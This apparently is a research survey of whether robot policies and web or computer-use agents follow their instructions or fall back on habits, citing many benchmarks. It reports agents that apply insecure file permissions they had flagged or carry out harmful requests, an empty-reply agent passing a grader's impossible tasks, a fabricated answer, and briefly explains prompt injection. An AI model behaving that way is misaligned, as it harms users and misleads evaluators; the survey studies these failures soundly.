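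RationalVLA completed an average of 2.26 valid tasks in a row after a defective instruction, and 2.48 without one. The movement policy alone, fine-tuned to stay still for defective instructions, completed 0.88. Adding GPT-4o to screen the instructions raised this to 1.30. With only valid, familiar instructions, RationalVLA completed 3.53 tasks and the movement policy 3.35, so learning to reject did not reduce its ordinary performance. The score for sequences with a defective instruction doesn't count that instruction, so it measures how well the robot recovered rather than how often it rejected correctly.

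Declining is harder once the robot is holding something. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, let an ordinary OpenVLA-OFT policy begin a task and then handed control to versions trained not to do it. Some did not turn on the stove when they controlled the arm from the start, but turned it on in every trial when they took over midway. Others did not place a wine bottle but dropped it.

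To fix this, they trained the policy to hold the arm and gripper steady at every stage of the prohibited task. After a takeover, completion of prohibited tasks fell from 99.7% to 1.3%, and the robot dropped nothing. When they trained the policy only on holding still, it also failed all its permitted tasks in the Spatial and Object suites. Including demonstrations of those tasks kept success at 96.9% and 93.1%, close to the original 99.2% and 94.2%. But the developers choose the prohibited task in advance, so this training doesn't teach the robot to recognise that a new request is impossible.

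## Agents that respond to the words but not to the scene

An agent can also have the opposite problem to a scene habit, where its instruction triggers a movement learned in training regardless of the scene. The robot that moves to a certain spot whenever it receives the word "ketchup" is an example. It would pass a swap test among trained tasks as long as every object stayed in its usual place.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* describes this failure by comparing two idealised policies:

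Lookup policy: π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

Grounded policy: π(a | o, ℓ) = π(a | g(o, r(ℓ)))

Here k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to ℓ, and the lookup policy carries out the movement paired with it. The grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), and finds it in the current scene o, written g(o, r(ℓ)). Only the grounded policy's formula contains o. No working robot fits the lookup formula exactly, because the arm needs its cameras to grasp anything, so the important distinction is whether the scene helps to decide which object the arm goes for.

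The table shows what to expect in an Object scene where the designated task is to fetch the salad dressing.

| Change | Scene habit | Lookup policy | Grounded policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same request in other words | Fetches the salad dressing | Fetches it if the closest training instruction is still the right one | Fetches the salad dressing |
| Salad dressing and milk trade places | Picks up the milk | Picks up the milk | Fetches the salad dressing |
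| Request for the ketchup, which is not in its usual place | Fetches the salad dressing | Goes to the ketchup's usual place | Fetches the ketchup |

### Harmless and action-changing perturbations

A harmless perturbation changes a test without changing the right action, for example by rewording the request or recolouring an object. An action-changing perturbation, such as moving the target or asking for a different one, means the robot has to do something else to succeed. A lookup policy should cope with most harmless perturbations and fail many action-changing ones.

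*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* tested this on LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that contains both kinds, after fixing a software bug in it. The table gives π0.5's success rates over 500 trials per condition.

| Suite | Original | Reworded | Objects look different | Objects swap places | Different task requested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 98.4% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 46.6% | 53.0% |
| Object | 98.6% | 99.0% | 94.4% | 18.2% | 11.0% |
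| Goal | 96.4% | 94.6% | 88.8% | 34.2% | 21.2% |
| Long | 91.8% | 90.8% | 66.8% | 9.4% | 17.0% |

The average success rate across the four altered conditions on the Object suite is 56%, but none of the individual rates is close to that. GR00T N1.7 shows an even sharper contrast, succeeding in at least 88% of reworded trials on every suite but in no more than 2.2% when objects swapped places. The new tasks were feasible, since a scripted controller given the objects' exact positions completed 90 of 100 on the Object suite.

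π0.5's 21.2% for different tasks in the Goal kitchen is far below its score on swaps among the ten trained tasks, because LIBERO-PRO makes new requests, such as putting the plate on the cabinet instead of the bowl.

### What the robot does when it fails

An annotator labelled what π0.5 did in 381 trials with altered instructions or scenes. The robot did the original task in 52% of them, another demonstrated task in 15%, and a mixture of familiar movements in 1%. Together, these familiar behaviours made up 69% of trials, with the discrepancy due to rounding. The robot followed or nearly followed the changed requirement in 27% of trials and moved incoherently in 4%. For GR00T N1.7, the figures were 73% familiar, 14% correct or nearly correct, and 13% incoherent.

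The 69% is an underestimate, because some of the changes were so mild that the familiar behaviour could still be right. Excluding those changes raises the share to 87% of 291 trials. A second annotator independently labelled 117 trials and agreed in 91% of them on whether the robot had fallen back on familiar behaviour.

The wording affected which demonstrated task the robot performed. In the Goal kitchen, π0.5 did the original task in 27 of 33 trials when only the verb changed. When several parts of the instruction changed at once, it did the original task in 7 of 30 trials and another demonstrated task in 21.

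In three tests on the Object suite, the researchers kept the instruction the same and moved the objects. When they moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 trials. When they swapped the target with another object, π0.5 still went to the target's old place in 25 of 30. In the last test, they made the same kind of swap and then moved the object now in the target's old place by 10 cm. In all nine trials, the robot followed that object to its new position and picked it up, although it was the wrong one. The robot was using its cameras to guide its hand, but not to correct its choice of object.

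These tests cannot distinguish a lookup policy from a scene habit, because the instruction and the layout would both send the agent to the old place. Asking for a different object in an unchanged scene separates the two. In the swaps from *Seeing Is Not Reaching* described earlier, π0.5 mostly behaved like a lookup policy and OpenVLA-OFT like one with a scene habit, so lookup describes only some VLAs in these scenes.

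### Replacing the internal state

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* examined 45 Goal trials in which an altered instruction had led a robot controlled by π0.5 to do another demonstrated task. For each trial, the researchers took the internal state that the model's vision-language part passes to its action part and compared it with the states that the ten training instructions would have produced in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest state belonged to the task the robot did. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials, so the similarity between the model's internal states reflects more than shared words.

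In the replacement experiment, the robot worked on an Object task, but at every step its action part received a state computed from the opening image and instruction of a different task. The researchers tried all 50 suitable pairs of tasks, four times each. π0.5's gripper ended nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 when it kept its own state. For GR00T N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200 trials. Neither model completed either task in any trial with a replaced state, perhaps because the state no longer changed as the arm moved.

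Changing the state changes where the arm goes, which adds a causal link to the behavioural evidence. This is not evidence for lookup in particular, because a grounded policy would also turn towards another object if someone replaced its encoding of the task. The replacement state also contained the other task's image, so the words may not have caused the change of direction.

A narrower test on the 45 Goal trials kept the image fixed and substituted the states for other instructions, one prediction at a time. The resulting change in movement was more similar to the demonstrated movement for the substituted task than to those for other tasks, with an average cosine similarity of 0.44 against 0.18 (1 would mean the same direction). The part of the state that comes from the instruction therefore influences the movement, but the evidence for lookup still comes mainly from what the robots did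 when objects moved.

### Same instruction, different scenes, different actions

Ordinary demonstrations permit a lookup policy for much the same reason that they permit a scene habit. If d is the place the arm has to reach, then:

I(o; d | ℓ) ≤ H(d | ℓ)

The scene can help predict d only to the extent that the instruction leaves d uncertain. In the Object suite, each target is in nearly the same place in all its demonstrations, so the instruction alone almost determines d (H(d | ℓ) is about 0), and training does not reward looking for the object.

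More demonstrations of the same kind do not change this. When π0.5 was trained on anywhere from a quarter to all of LIBERO's data, its success on action-changing perturbations stayed at least 34 points below its success on the original tasks.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* proposes Equivariant Counterfactual Training (ECT), which adds demonstrations where the same instruction requires a different movement. CAST, described earlier, instead kept the scene and changed the instruction. In LIBERO, the ECT software mirrors a demonstration's layout and gripper path, replays the result in the simulator, and keeps it if the robot succeeds. Training can also process each demonstration and its counterpart in the same update.

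The first attempt on the Object suite, mirroring the scenes front to back, reduced success on the ordinary tasks from 94% to 24%. The researchers think the main landmarks stayed in similar parts of the image, so the policy learned conflicting movements for scenes it could barely tell apart. Left-to-right mirroring kept success at 93%, and adding a shift to the front-to-back version raised it to 97%. Different actions therefore help only if the scene makes clear which one is right. Even these versions succeeded at most 2% of the time when objects swapped places, so making the scenes distinguishable was not enough.

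Training on all four suites together worked better. Compared with a matched model trained on ordinary data, ECT raised average success from 36% to 59% when objects swapped places, and from 21% to 28% when the instruction was for a different task. Most of the gain for swapped objects came from the new demonstrations. Processing counterparts together added two to five percentage points on three suites and nothing on the Object suite.

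The policy improved on the parts of the instruction that the new data varied. When asked to put the bowl somewhere new in the Spatial scenes, the official π0.5 still put it at the original destination in 29 of 30 trials, while the ECT version did so in 3. When asked to pick up a different object, both still picked up the bowl. Every Spatial instruction in the training data names the bowl, so training had never required the policy to use that word.

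The researchers also trained π0.5 to put four objects into a box with a real arm. Each version received 400 demonstrations, either all in one layout or spread over four mirrored layouts. They then tested the arm with the objects and box at positions that were in none of the training layouts. The single-layout version succeeded in 3 of 40 trials, and the full ECT version, which used all four layouts, succeeded in 35. In the original layout, the single-layout version succeeded in 40 trials and the full ECT version in 37. Both had the same number of demonstrations, so the variety of layouts probably explains most of the difference at the new positions. A version trained on the four layouts without processing counterparts together succeeded in 30 trials there, and chance could account for the five-trial gap between it and the full version.

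### Objects the model locates but does not reach

*Seeing Is Not Reaching* makes a related diagnosis but finds that π0.5 can often locate a moved object. The researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, kept the instruction the same, and recorded where the gripper first closed. Five other VLAs closed it at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 trials. π0.5 did so in 121 of 200 trials and reached the moved object in 42.

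Inside the models, attention from the object's name to the moved object also differed. It was 6.4 times the average across the image in π0.5 but below average in π0, so π0 shows no sign of connecting the name with the object's new position.

The instruction can influence π0.5's movement by two routes. It can affect how the model processes the image, which the action part then reads, or the action part can read the instruction directly. The researchers blocked each route in turn and counted how often the robot reached the moved object. They used a stricter count that excluded moved objects in another task's usual target position, since the robot might have gone there from memory. The unmodified model reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the image route reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

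The same instruction therefore directed the arm towards both the object and its old place. In the original scenes, where the object is still in its old place, π0.5 reached it in 199 of 200 trials even with the direct route blocked, so ordinary tests would not have revealed the conflict.

The researchers used this to correct the policy without retraining it. π0.5 produces a movement by repeatedly adjusting random numbers, and their method, Pathway-Separated Guidance, changes each adjustment v:

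ṽ = v + a · v_g − b · v_d

Here v_g is the effect of the route through the image and v_d is that of the direct route, each measured by blocking the route and recording how v changes. With a = 5 and b = 1, success on the Object suite with exchanged positions rose from 16.6% to 40.8%, while success on the original LIBERO tasks fell only from 96.7% to 95.2%.

Counterfactual Action Guidance, which amplifies the whole instruction, also strengthens the model's tendency to reach for an object's old place. With it, π0.5 reached the moved alphabet soup in 5 of 50 trials, down from 21. Most of the time, the gripper closed on the butter that now stood where the soup had been.

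Pathway-Separated Guidance doesn't help when the model fails to connect an object's name with the object. The robot reached for the BBQ sauce no more often with the guidance than without it, and in that case the name did not draw the model's attention to the right object. So a robot that returns to the old place may have failed to locate the object, or may have located it and gone to the old place anyway.

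In the Goal kitchen, π0.5 reached every target that moved less than 20 cm, but only 24% of those that moved more than 30 cm. So the 10 cm shifts in the nine trials with the wrong object were well within the range where π0.5 can adjust its movement.

### Familiar objects in unfamiliar places

If lookup comes from always seeing an object in one place, varying the object's placement should reduce it. Emukpere, Deffayet and Renders (2026) tested this in *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding*, using five objects on a simulated table and instructions such as "grasp the apple". They trained SmolVLA with each object in three of five regions, then tested it with each object in its other two. They scored whether the robot held the requested object at the end, whether it grasped anything at all, and whether the gripper ended within 5 cm of the requested object.

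With familiar pairings of object and region, SmolVLA ended near the requested object in all 100 trials and held it in 44. The instruction left three possible regions, so the policy must have used the scene to choose among them. With new pairings, it ended near the requested object in 2 trials and never held it, although it grasped something in 31. Choosing a region at random would have brought it near the right object in about 20 trials. The policy had apparently learned to choose among the regions it knew for each object, possibly by recognising whole arrangements, rather than to find the object wherever it was.

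Several correct movements per instruction were not enough here, which is a caution for ECT. The real arm with four layouts did generalise to new positions, but it ran a larger model and differed in many other ways, so the two experiments do not show how much variety a policy needs.

Emukpere and colleagues also trained SmolVLA with increasingly random placements, this time without holding out any pairings.

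| Area in which each object could appear | Held the requested object | Grasped anything | Ended near the requested object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 6 cm | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 8 × 12 cm | 37% | 48% | 93% |
| 12 × 16 cm | 41% | 50% | 100% |
| Whole table | 2% | 12% | 4% |

They conclude that the policies keep their ability to grasp but increasingly fail to choose the right object. The table supports this only in part. In the two middle rows, the gripper nearly always ended near the right object, so most failures were failed grasps. When objects could appear anywhere, SmolVLA succeeded in only 15% of trials even with only one object present, so it had trouble grasping as well as choosing. Increasing the training data from 10,000 to 100,000 demonstrations did not help it there.

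### Rewording the instruction

Rewording the instruction is a different test, because the right action stays the same. It cannot affect a policy that ignores its instruction, but a lookup policy fails if the new wording is closest to the wrong training instruction.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (*LIBERO-Para*, 2026) wrote 4,092 rewordings of the instructions in the Goal suite. With these rewordings, the success rates of the seven model configurations they tested fell by 22.8 to 51.9 percentage points. π0.5 fell from 97.6% to 71.4%, and one version of OpenVLA-OFT from 97.9% to 64.7%. Replacing the object's name with a synonym, such as "range" for "stove", lowered success the most. In 80–96% of failures, the arm's path was unlike the successful paths for the task, which suggests that the arm was attempting the wrong task rather than performing the right one badly.

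Not all of these failures are misunderstandings. One rewording is "Is the stove heating up?", which a person might reasonably answer without touching the stove. Success on questions and hints averaged about 48%.

Kim and colleagues also propose a score, PRIDE, that gives more credit for success on difficult rewordings. Each success earns the distance between the original and the new instruction:

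distance = 1 − (½ · S_K + ½ · S_T)

S_K measures how similar the key words are, and S_T measures how similar the grammatical structure is. VLA-Adapter had a 46.3% success rate but a PRIDE score of only 36.1, because it succeeded mainly on the easier rewordings.

Newer models do better on this benchmark. *CoBoVLA* (2026) reports 81.1% for its own policy, and the best model in *IndustrialVLA-Bench* (2026) scores 82.2%.

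How much a policy loses depends on how the instructions are reworded. π0.5 lost less than two points on LIBERO-PRO's rewordings in the same kitchen. In *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) measured losses of 7.2 points for π0.5 and 10.4 for OpenVLA-OFT. These losses were smaller than on LIBERO-Para, probably because the rewordings were meant to preserve every reference to an object.

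An agent's success rate can also stay stable when its instructions are reworded because the agent isn't using the words. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes language among seven kinds of change to LIBERO's tasks. In an earlier version of the paper (2025), with altered language, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 99.0% of trials in the Object suite and 53.2% in the Goal suite. It also succeeds in almost every Object trial with no instruction at all, so its higher score there may not mean it handles altered language better.

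To separate robustness from indifference, Li and colleagues gave policies another task's instruction and counted how often they still did the original task. They define the language share as the fraction of success that depends on having the right instruction:

language share = (success with the right instruction − success with the wrong one) / success with the right instruction

OpenVLA-OFT's share was 2% on Object and 100% on Goal, and rewording clearly reduced its success only on Goal. The older OpenVLA had shares of at least 97% on every suite, and rewording lowered its success by 15.6 to 38.0 points. But a high share does not always mean a loss. π0.5's share on Object was 67%, and rewording made almost no difference there.

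Training on varied wording largely removes the problem. Hou and Zhao cite an audit that found that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA training datasets were linguistically unique. When Li and colleagues trained OpenVLA further on reworded instructions for the Spatial suite, its 38.0-point loss from rewording became a gain of 2.0, within the margin of error. The same amount of training on the original wording left a loss of 32.0. When given the wrong instruction, the improved policy did the original task in only 2.8% of trials, so its stability did not come from ignoring language.

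Training on reworded instructions can still produce a lookup policy, because it may only link more sentences to the same movement. In the real-arm tests in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, the version trained in a single layout succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with a reworded instruction, but in only 3 of 40 when the objects and box were in new places.

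## Web and computer-use agents

On a web page or computer screen, a scene habit is doing the usual thing there, such as completing the purchase or submitting the form. All three tests can use the same page, such as a checkout page that shows a pair of running shoes in size 42, a button to place the order, a link to save the shoes for later, and a menu in which size 46 is out of stock.

| Request | Kind of test | Agent with a scene habit | Agent that follows the request and checks the page |
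|---|---|---|---|
| "Buy this" | None (the ordinary task) | Places the order | Places the order |
| "Save it for later" | Counterfactual | Places the order | Moves the shoes to the saved list |
| Empty | Null | Places the order | Waits or asks what to do |
| "Buy this in size 46" | Contradictory | Orders size 42 | Reports that size 46 is out of stock |

An agent that orders size 42 when the user wanted size 46 may be acting on a habit triggered by the page, or it may have read the request, missed the notice that size 46 was out of stock and bought what the page allowed. The request "Save it for later" is a more informative test because it asks for an action other than buying, and the page supports that action. Most research on these agents, however, has used requests that they should decline.

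### Conflicting requests on phone screens

*Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) introduces ConflictGUI, a benchmark that pairs ordinary requests with conflicting ones on the same Android screenshot. In 1,122 cases the request conflicts with itself, as in "Tap the 'Delete' button in order to save the file." In another 1,174 it conflicts with the screen, for example by asking for an item under $500 when the only one costs $842.03. Language models wrote the conflicting requests, and human annotators checked them. The agent chooses one action per screenshot, and the only correct response to a conflict is to end the task and report failure.

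On average, the ten models tested carried out 74% of the ordinary requests but stopped for only 9% of the requests that contradicted themselves and 5% of those that conflicted with the screen. They went ahead with the same type of action that the ordinary request required for 72% of the self-contradictory requests and 74% of those that conflicted with the screen.

This rate of carrying on treats all taps as the same action, wherever they land. It also counts an agent that taps "Delete" after the request above as carrying on, although the first half of the sentence is an instruction to do so. The results therefore show that the agents rarely decline a request, but not that the screen determines what they do.

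Huang and colleagues' remedy, ConflictGuard, has two parts. The first is a prompt that tells the agent to check the request for contradictions, compare it with the screen, and end the task if it finds a conflict. The second changes the model's internal activity h just before and while it produces an action:

h′ = h + m · α · v

Here v is a pattern that pushes the model towards ending the task. The researchers obtained it by contrasting the model's activity for "terminate" answers with its activity for "click" answers. The strength of the push is α. The switch m is 1 if the model's activity resembles the activity that conflicting requests typically cause, and 0 otherwise.

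The table shows results for five of the ten models, averaged over the two kinds of conflict. ConflictGuard needs access to a model's internal activity, so the researchers could not apply it to GPT-5 or Claude.

| Model | Ordinary requests carried out, no remedy | Stopped at a conflict, no remedy | Stopped, prompt only | Stopped, ConflictGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.2% | 2.8% | 49.5% | – |
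| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.7% | 21.5% | 50.3% | – |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 77.4% | 8.4% | 41.8% | 77.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 77.6% | 5.1% | 23.7% | 44.4% |
| UI-Venus-1.5-8B | 74.6% | 1.4% | 3.1% | 55.4% |

With the prompt, GPT-5 stopped at half of the conflicts and carried out as many ordinary requests as before. It could evidently detect many conflicts but did not act on them by default. Part of the gain may come from the prompt telling the agents which response to give, rather than from closer checking. Similar prompts did not reliably help robot policies.

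Across the five models that received ConflictGuard, the average rate of stopping at a conflict rose from 6.9% to 58.6%, while success on ordinary requests fell only from 75.8% to 73.2%. The switch prevents a larger drop. When the researchers applied the push to every request, UI-TARS's success on ordinary requests fell to 29.2%.

Without any readjustment, ConflictGuard raised Qwen3-VL-8B's rate of correct refusals from 19.2% to 73.2% on another benchmark, which has requests for unsupported or ambiguous screen elements. This suggests that the switch learned to recognise more than the style of the generated requests. ConflictGuard helped less in 50 longer tasks where the conflict emerged only after several steps, raising the same model's rate from 2% to 36%.

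### Blind goal-directedness

*Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested computer-use agents, which can operate a whole desktop, on complete tasks. It defines "blind goal-directedness" as a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of whether it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. The benchmark has 90 tasks. In a third of them, a harmless-looking request leads to harmful material, such as a file containing a threat that the agent is asked to post. Another third are ambiguous, and the rest are contradictory or impossible, such as a request to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them.

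A language model judged whether the agent set out to do the undesirable thing and whether it finished. On average, nine models set out to do it in 80.8% of tasks and finished in 41.3%. For contradictory and impossible requests, the figures were 87.4% and 28.9%. That completion rate is low partly because nearly half of these tasks cannot be completed.

The researchers refined the tasks in pilot runs until they reliably provoked the behaviour, so the 80.8% is not an estimate of how often agents behave this way in everyday use. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

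The agents' written reasoning suggests that they give the request too much weight and the evidence on the screen too little, a problem Shayegani and colleagues call "request-primacy". OpenAI's o4-mini wrote that the requested file permissions were insecure, named a safer setting, and then applied the insecure one. Claude Sonnet 4 noted that a 20,000 GB partition would not fit on a 54 GB disk but went ahead because the user had asked for it. This problem differs from a scene habit and is almost the opposite of ignoring the instruction.

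A prompt to reflect before each step reduced the behaviour from 63.3% to 21.1% of tasks for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. As with ConflictGUI, some of these agents could recognise a bad request but often did not act on that without a reminder.

### Agents that do nothing

An agent that does nothing can score well on a test where the right response is often to stop. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found this problem in τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. In its airline section, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes. The grader checks only that the booking database stays the same, so an agent that returns empty responses passes all of these tasks. That agent scores 38%, while an agent based on GPT-4o scores 35%. In the retail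 section, 6% of the tasks have the same flaw. WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on copies of real websites, accepts an empty reply to questions whose correct answer is "N/A".

A do-nothing agent ignores both the request and the page, so its score measures only how often the grader rewards inaction. To measure how well web pages predict their tasks, someone would have to run an agent that sees the page but not the request. This would be the web equivalent of a robot policy trained without language, whose score measures how well the scene predicts the task.

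The same check is useful for ConflictGUI. Its test set has 1,800 ordinary requests and 1,696 conflicting ones, so an agent that ended every task at once would score 48.5% overall. None of the ten models scored that high without help, and the best, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 46.2%. Huang and colleagues also report results for ordinary and conflicting requests separately, so that the overall score doesn't mislead readers.

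Another safeguard is to keep the request the same and vary the site. *AgentHeal* (2026) tests how agents cope when they cannot open the page they need. It repeats each of its 225 requests on three versions of a simulated web, which separates agents that find a genuine replacement from those that always answer or always give up.

### Changing the goal midway

*DYNAREV* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) changes the user's goal while the agent is working, so the agent must do something new instead of stopping. A user might ask for a flight from Los Angeles to Boston and, once the search results appear, rule out overnight flights. A revision can add a requirement, replace one, or replace one only if a condition holds, such as a large price difference. Each revision arrives at a stage that any successful attempt must pass through, so agents working at different speeds receive it at the same point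 in the task.

Five models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, attempted the 181 tasks. A language model judged whether the agent's next steps fitted the revised goal. Averaged over tasks, they did for 66.8–69.4% of revisions, depending on the agent. The share of tasks in which an agent met every requirement ranged from 28.2% to 43.1%.

The score for next steps measures instruction dependence only roughly, because it compares those steps with the new goal, not with what the agent would have done without that goal. An agent that was already opening a daytime flight would appear to respond to the ban on overnight flights.

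An agent's immediate response to a revision is also a weak predictor of its final answer. Claude Opus 5.5's final answers met an average of 67.7% of the revised requirements when its next steps fitted the revision, and 62.8% when they didn't. GPT-6.1 Sol had the largest gap, at 58.7% and 46.5%. Agents may respond after the steps the judge checks or meet some requirements by chance, and the judge may make mistakes.

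A smaller experiment with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash reveals more about the role of the page. Under the usual procedure, the agent met an average of 64.7% of the requirements. This rose to 71.8% when the researchers rewrote all the instructions so far as one up-to-date request and left the browser as it was. Clearing the record of the agent's earlier actions made almost no difference (64.8%), and resetting the browser lowered the average to 58.6%.

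The agent benefited from the progress it had already made in the browser, which suggests that the open page was not tying it to its old goal. But resetting the browser also forced the agent to repeat work within the same 100-step limit, which could have hidden some benefit of the reset. The gain from rewriting suggests that combining several instructions was part of the difficulty.

### Two requests on one screen

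The closest equivalents to the robots' instruction swaps are tests of single clicks. Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *See, Think, Act*, showed agents a phone screen with a switch and asked them to turn a feature on or off. If the switch was already in the requested position, the agent was supposed to report that the task was complete. An agent that habitually clicks any switch it sees would choose the right type of action half the time.

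All the agents tended to click regardless of the switch's position, and most gave the exact right response less than half the time. GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored below 40%, partly because their clicks often missed. When a click was needed, they nearly always tried one but hit the switch only about 20% of the time. Qwen-2-VL-72B scored highest, at 66.4%, but it may have had an advantage because it was one of the two models that labelled the switches for the benchmark.

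This looks like a scene habit, in which a switch triggers a click, but the agents might instead be reluctant to finish without acting, since the alternative to clicking is again to stop. Wu and colleagues then trained four agents to identify the switch's current position, work out the requested one and compare the two, and accuracy rose by more than 30%.

*GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) includes 497 pairs of click requests. The two requests in each pair use the same screenshot but specify different spatial relations, for example the element to the left of a button and the one to its right. A model that always clicks the most conspicuous element gets at most one request in each pair right. In about half the pairs, the wording also differs in other ways.

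The best of 19 models, Claude Opus 4.7, clicked the correct element 31% of the time. Most errors were clicks that hit neither candidate, which happened on 60–92% of items. Clicks that did hit a candidate hit the correct one 82–90% of the time for left/right, above/below, nearest/farthest and first/second, but only about 55% of the time for inside/outside and visible/hidden, which is no better than chance.

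The models also seemed to favour elements on the left. Among clicks that landed on a candidate, 97% were correct when the requested element was on the left, and 72% when it was on the right. Jahin and Parvez suggest that common screen layouts may explain this preference, but they have not tested this.

Marking the two candidates on the screenshot removes most of the need to search. This raised GPT-5's accuracy from 30% to 87%, so GPT-5 can usually use the relation to choose between them. OS-Atlas, a smaller model trained for screens, rose from 10% to 52%, about what guessing between the two would give. OS-Atlas therefore seems to have trouble choosing between the elements as well as finding them.

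Jahin and Parvez also replaced the screenshot with a blank image, which lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy from 22.0% to 6.5%. This shows that the model needs the screenshot. A null test would keep the screenshot and remove the request. Such tests seem to be even rarer than swaps.

### Text that competes with the request

A robot's camera images seldom contain sentences that it could mistake for its instruction, but web pages are full of text. In a prompt injection attack, someone puts a command on a page for the agent to obey. An agent that obeys it acts on the scene instead of the user's request, but may not be doing so out of a habit from training, because the text works as a second instruction. Shayegani and colleagues treat such attacks as a separate line of research from blind goal-directedness.

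Many agents also receive the page's underlying structure, so some of this text may be invisible to the user. *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* (2026) created conflicts between that structure and the visible page. Qwen2.5-VL-7B followed the structure in 11% of cases when it gave its clicks as screen coordinates, and in 98% when it named the element by its text label. The output format largely determined whether the model relied on the structure or the visible page.

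Agents can also rely too little on the page. *EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that was asked what the health website WebMD says about burnout. Its search returned only loosely related pages, but it confidently gave an answer that appeared on none of them. Like a lookup policy, it responded to the words of the request without checking its surroundings.

### What a matched swap would look like

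Researchers have run thousands of trials that ask a robot to do a different feasible task in an unchanged scene. Few tests of web and computer-use agents change the request while keeping the page identical, and most of those test only a single click. The evidence shows that these agents often fail to stop when they should, but there is much less evidence on whether a familiar page can lead them to ignore a clear request to do something else.

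It is also harder to predict where such habits would form, because most of these agents build on general models whose training data are not public. LIBERO, by contrast, publishes which scenes go with which tasks. An agent has probably had less opportunity to form a habit on a shop's home page, which can lead to hundreds of different tasks, than on a checkout page, where most visits end in a purchase.

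A direct test could use a checkout page for running shoes. The experimenter would save an exact copy of the site, including its hidden structure and the contents of the basket, along with the agent's record of earlier steps. Every trial would start from this saved state and change only the request, which might be to buy the shoes, save them for later, change the quantity to two, or report the delivery date without ordering. Trials with an empty request would show which task the agent does by default, and repeated trials would show how much its behavior varies when the request stays the same.

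An agent with a strong scene habit would place the order in most of these trials. The experimenter should record these unrequested purchases separately from other failures, such as looking for the "save" link and not finding it.

The grader should check what changed on the site rather than which element the agent clicked. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compares these two methods on Gitea, a program for hosting code. Its tests include 193 requests that each match several elements with the same effect. Models clicked the designated element for only 28.5–35.2% of these requests, but their clicks had the right effect for 90.7–100%. If the checkout page had two "save for later" links, a grader that accepted only one could wrongly record that an agent had ignored the request.

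## Language models and familiar-looking prompts

A language model has a scene habit if a familiar format, puzzle or type of document triggers its usual response even when the instruction calls for another. An old riddle asks how a cowboy can arrive in a town on Friday, spend three days there and still leave on Friday. The trick is that Friday is the name of his horse. *The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) changes the second Friday to Monday, so the answer is that Monday comes three days after Friday. A model with a scene habit would still explain that Friday is a horse.

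This is only roughly equivalent to swapping a robot's instruction, because the changed word is part of the puzzle. A closer equivalent is to keep a multiple-choice question and its options the same but change the instruction from picking the right answer to picking a wrong one.

### Early experiments with misleading prompts

In 2021, researchers commonly assumed that describing a task in the prompt helps a model learn it, as it would help a person. Webson and Pavlick (2021), in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of their Prompts?*, tested this on natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another. They wrote more than 30 templates for presenting the two sentences:

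- **Instructive** templates ask whether the second sentence follows from the first.
- **Misleading** templates ask for something else, such as whether the text is sports news.
- **Irrelevant** templates add an unrelated sentence, for example about boiling bonito flakes.
- **Null** templates add nothing to the two sentences.

The models then learned from up to 256 labelled examples. Models ranging from ALBERT, with 235 million parameters, to GPT-3, with 175 billion, learned as fast with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Null templates usually gave much worse results. The models therefore benefited from having some text in the template, but often not from its meaning.

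The labelled examples make this result harder to interpret because they also reveal the task. If a model keeps judging whether one sentence follows from another when the prompt is about sports news, it is giving the answers it was trained to give. Tests without examples avoid this problem, but most of the models did little better than chance on them.

The exception was T0, a family of models trained on many tasks with written instructions. One version, T0++, scored 78% with a proper instruction and also 78% when the prompt asked whether the second sentence was grammatically correct. Obeying that prompt would have scored only 52.7%, because all the sentences are grammatical. Its prompts still had some effect, since T0++ was significantly more accurate with instructive templates as a group than with any other kind.

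The models were more sensitive to the meaning of the answer words. When ALBERT had to answer "no" for sentences that followed and "yes" for those that did not, its median accuracy after 32 examples was 22.2 points lower than with the normal meanings.

Kung and Peng (2023), in *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, studied instruction tuning, further training on many tasks, each with a written description. They trained a model with 770 million parameters on 756 tasks and tested it on 119 others. In one version, they reduced each description to the list of permitted answers, or removed it entirely if the task required free text. The model did almost as well as it did with full descriptions.

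Its prompts still contained two worked examples, which may have been enough to convey the task. But training on examples with wrong answers also made almost no difference when the model had at most 50 training items per task.

Much of the benefit came from learning the answer format. Training on one item per task raised the share of classification answers in the permitted form from 27% to 97%, and accuracy from about 13% to 43%, which is close to the 42.6% scored by choosing a permitted answer at random. With 200 items per task, accuracy reached 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the format.

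Kung and Peng got a different result with Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 52,000 varied instructions. Without the descriptions, its score for overlap with a reference answer fell from 44.4 to 34.8 on free-text tasks. Its accuracy on classification tasks fell only from 45.1% to 41.7%, perhaps because the prompt still included the permitted answers.

### The same question with the opposite instruction

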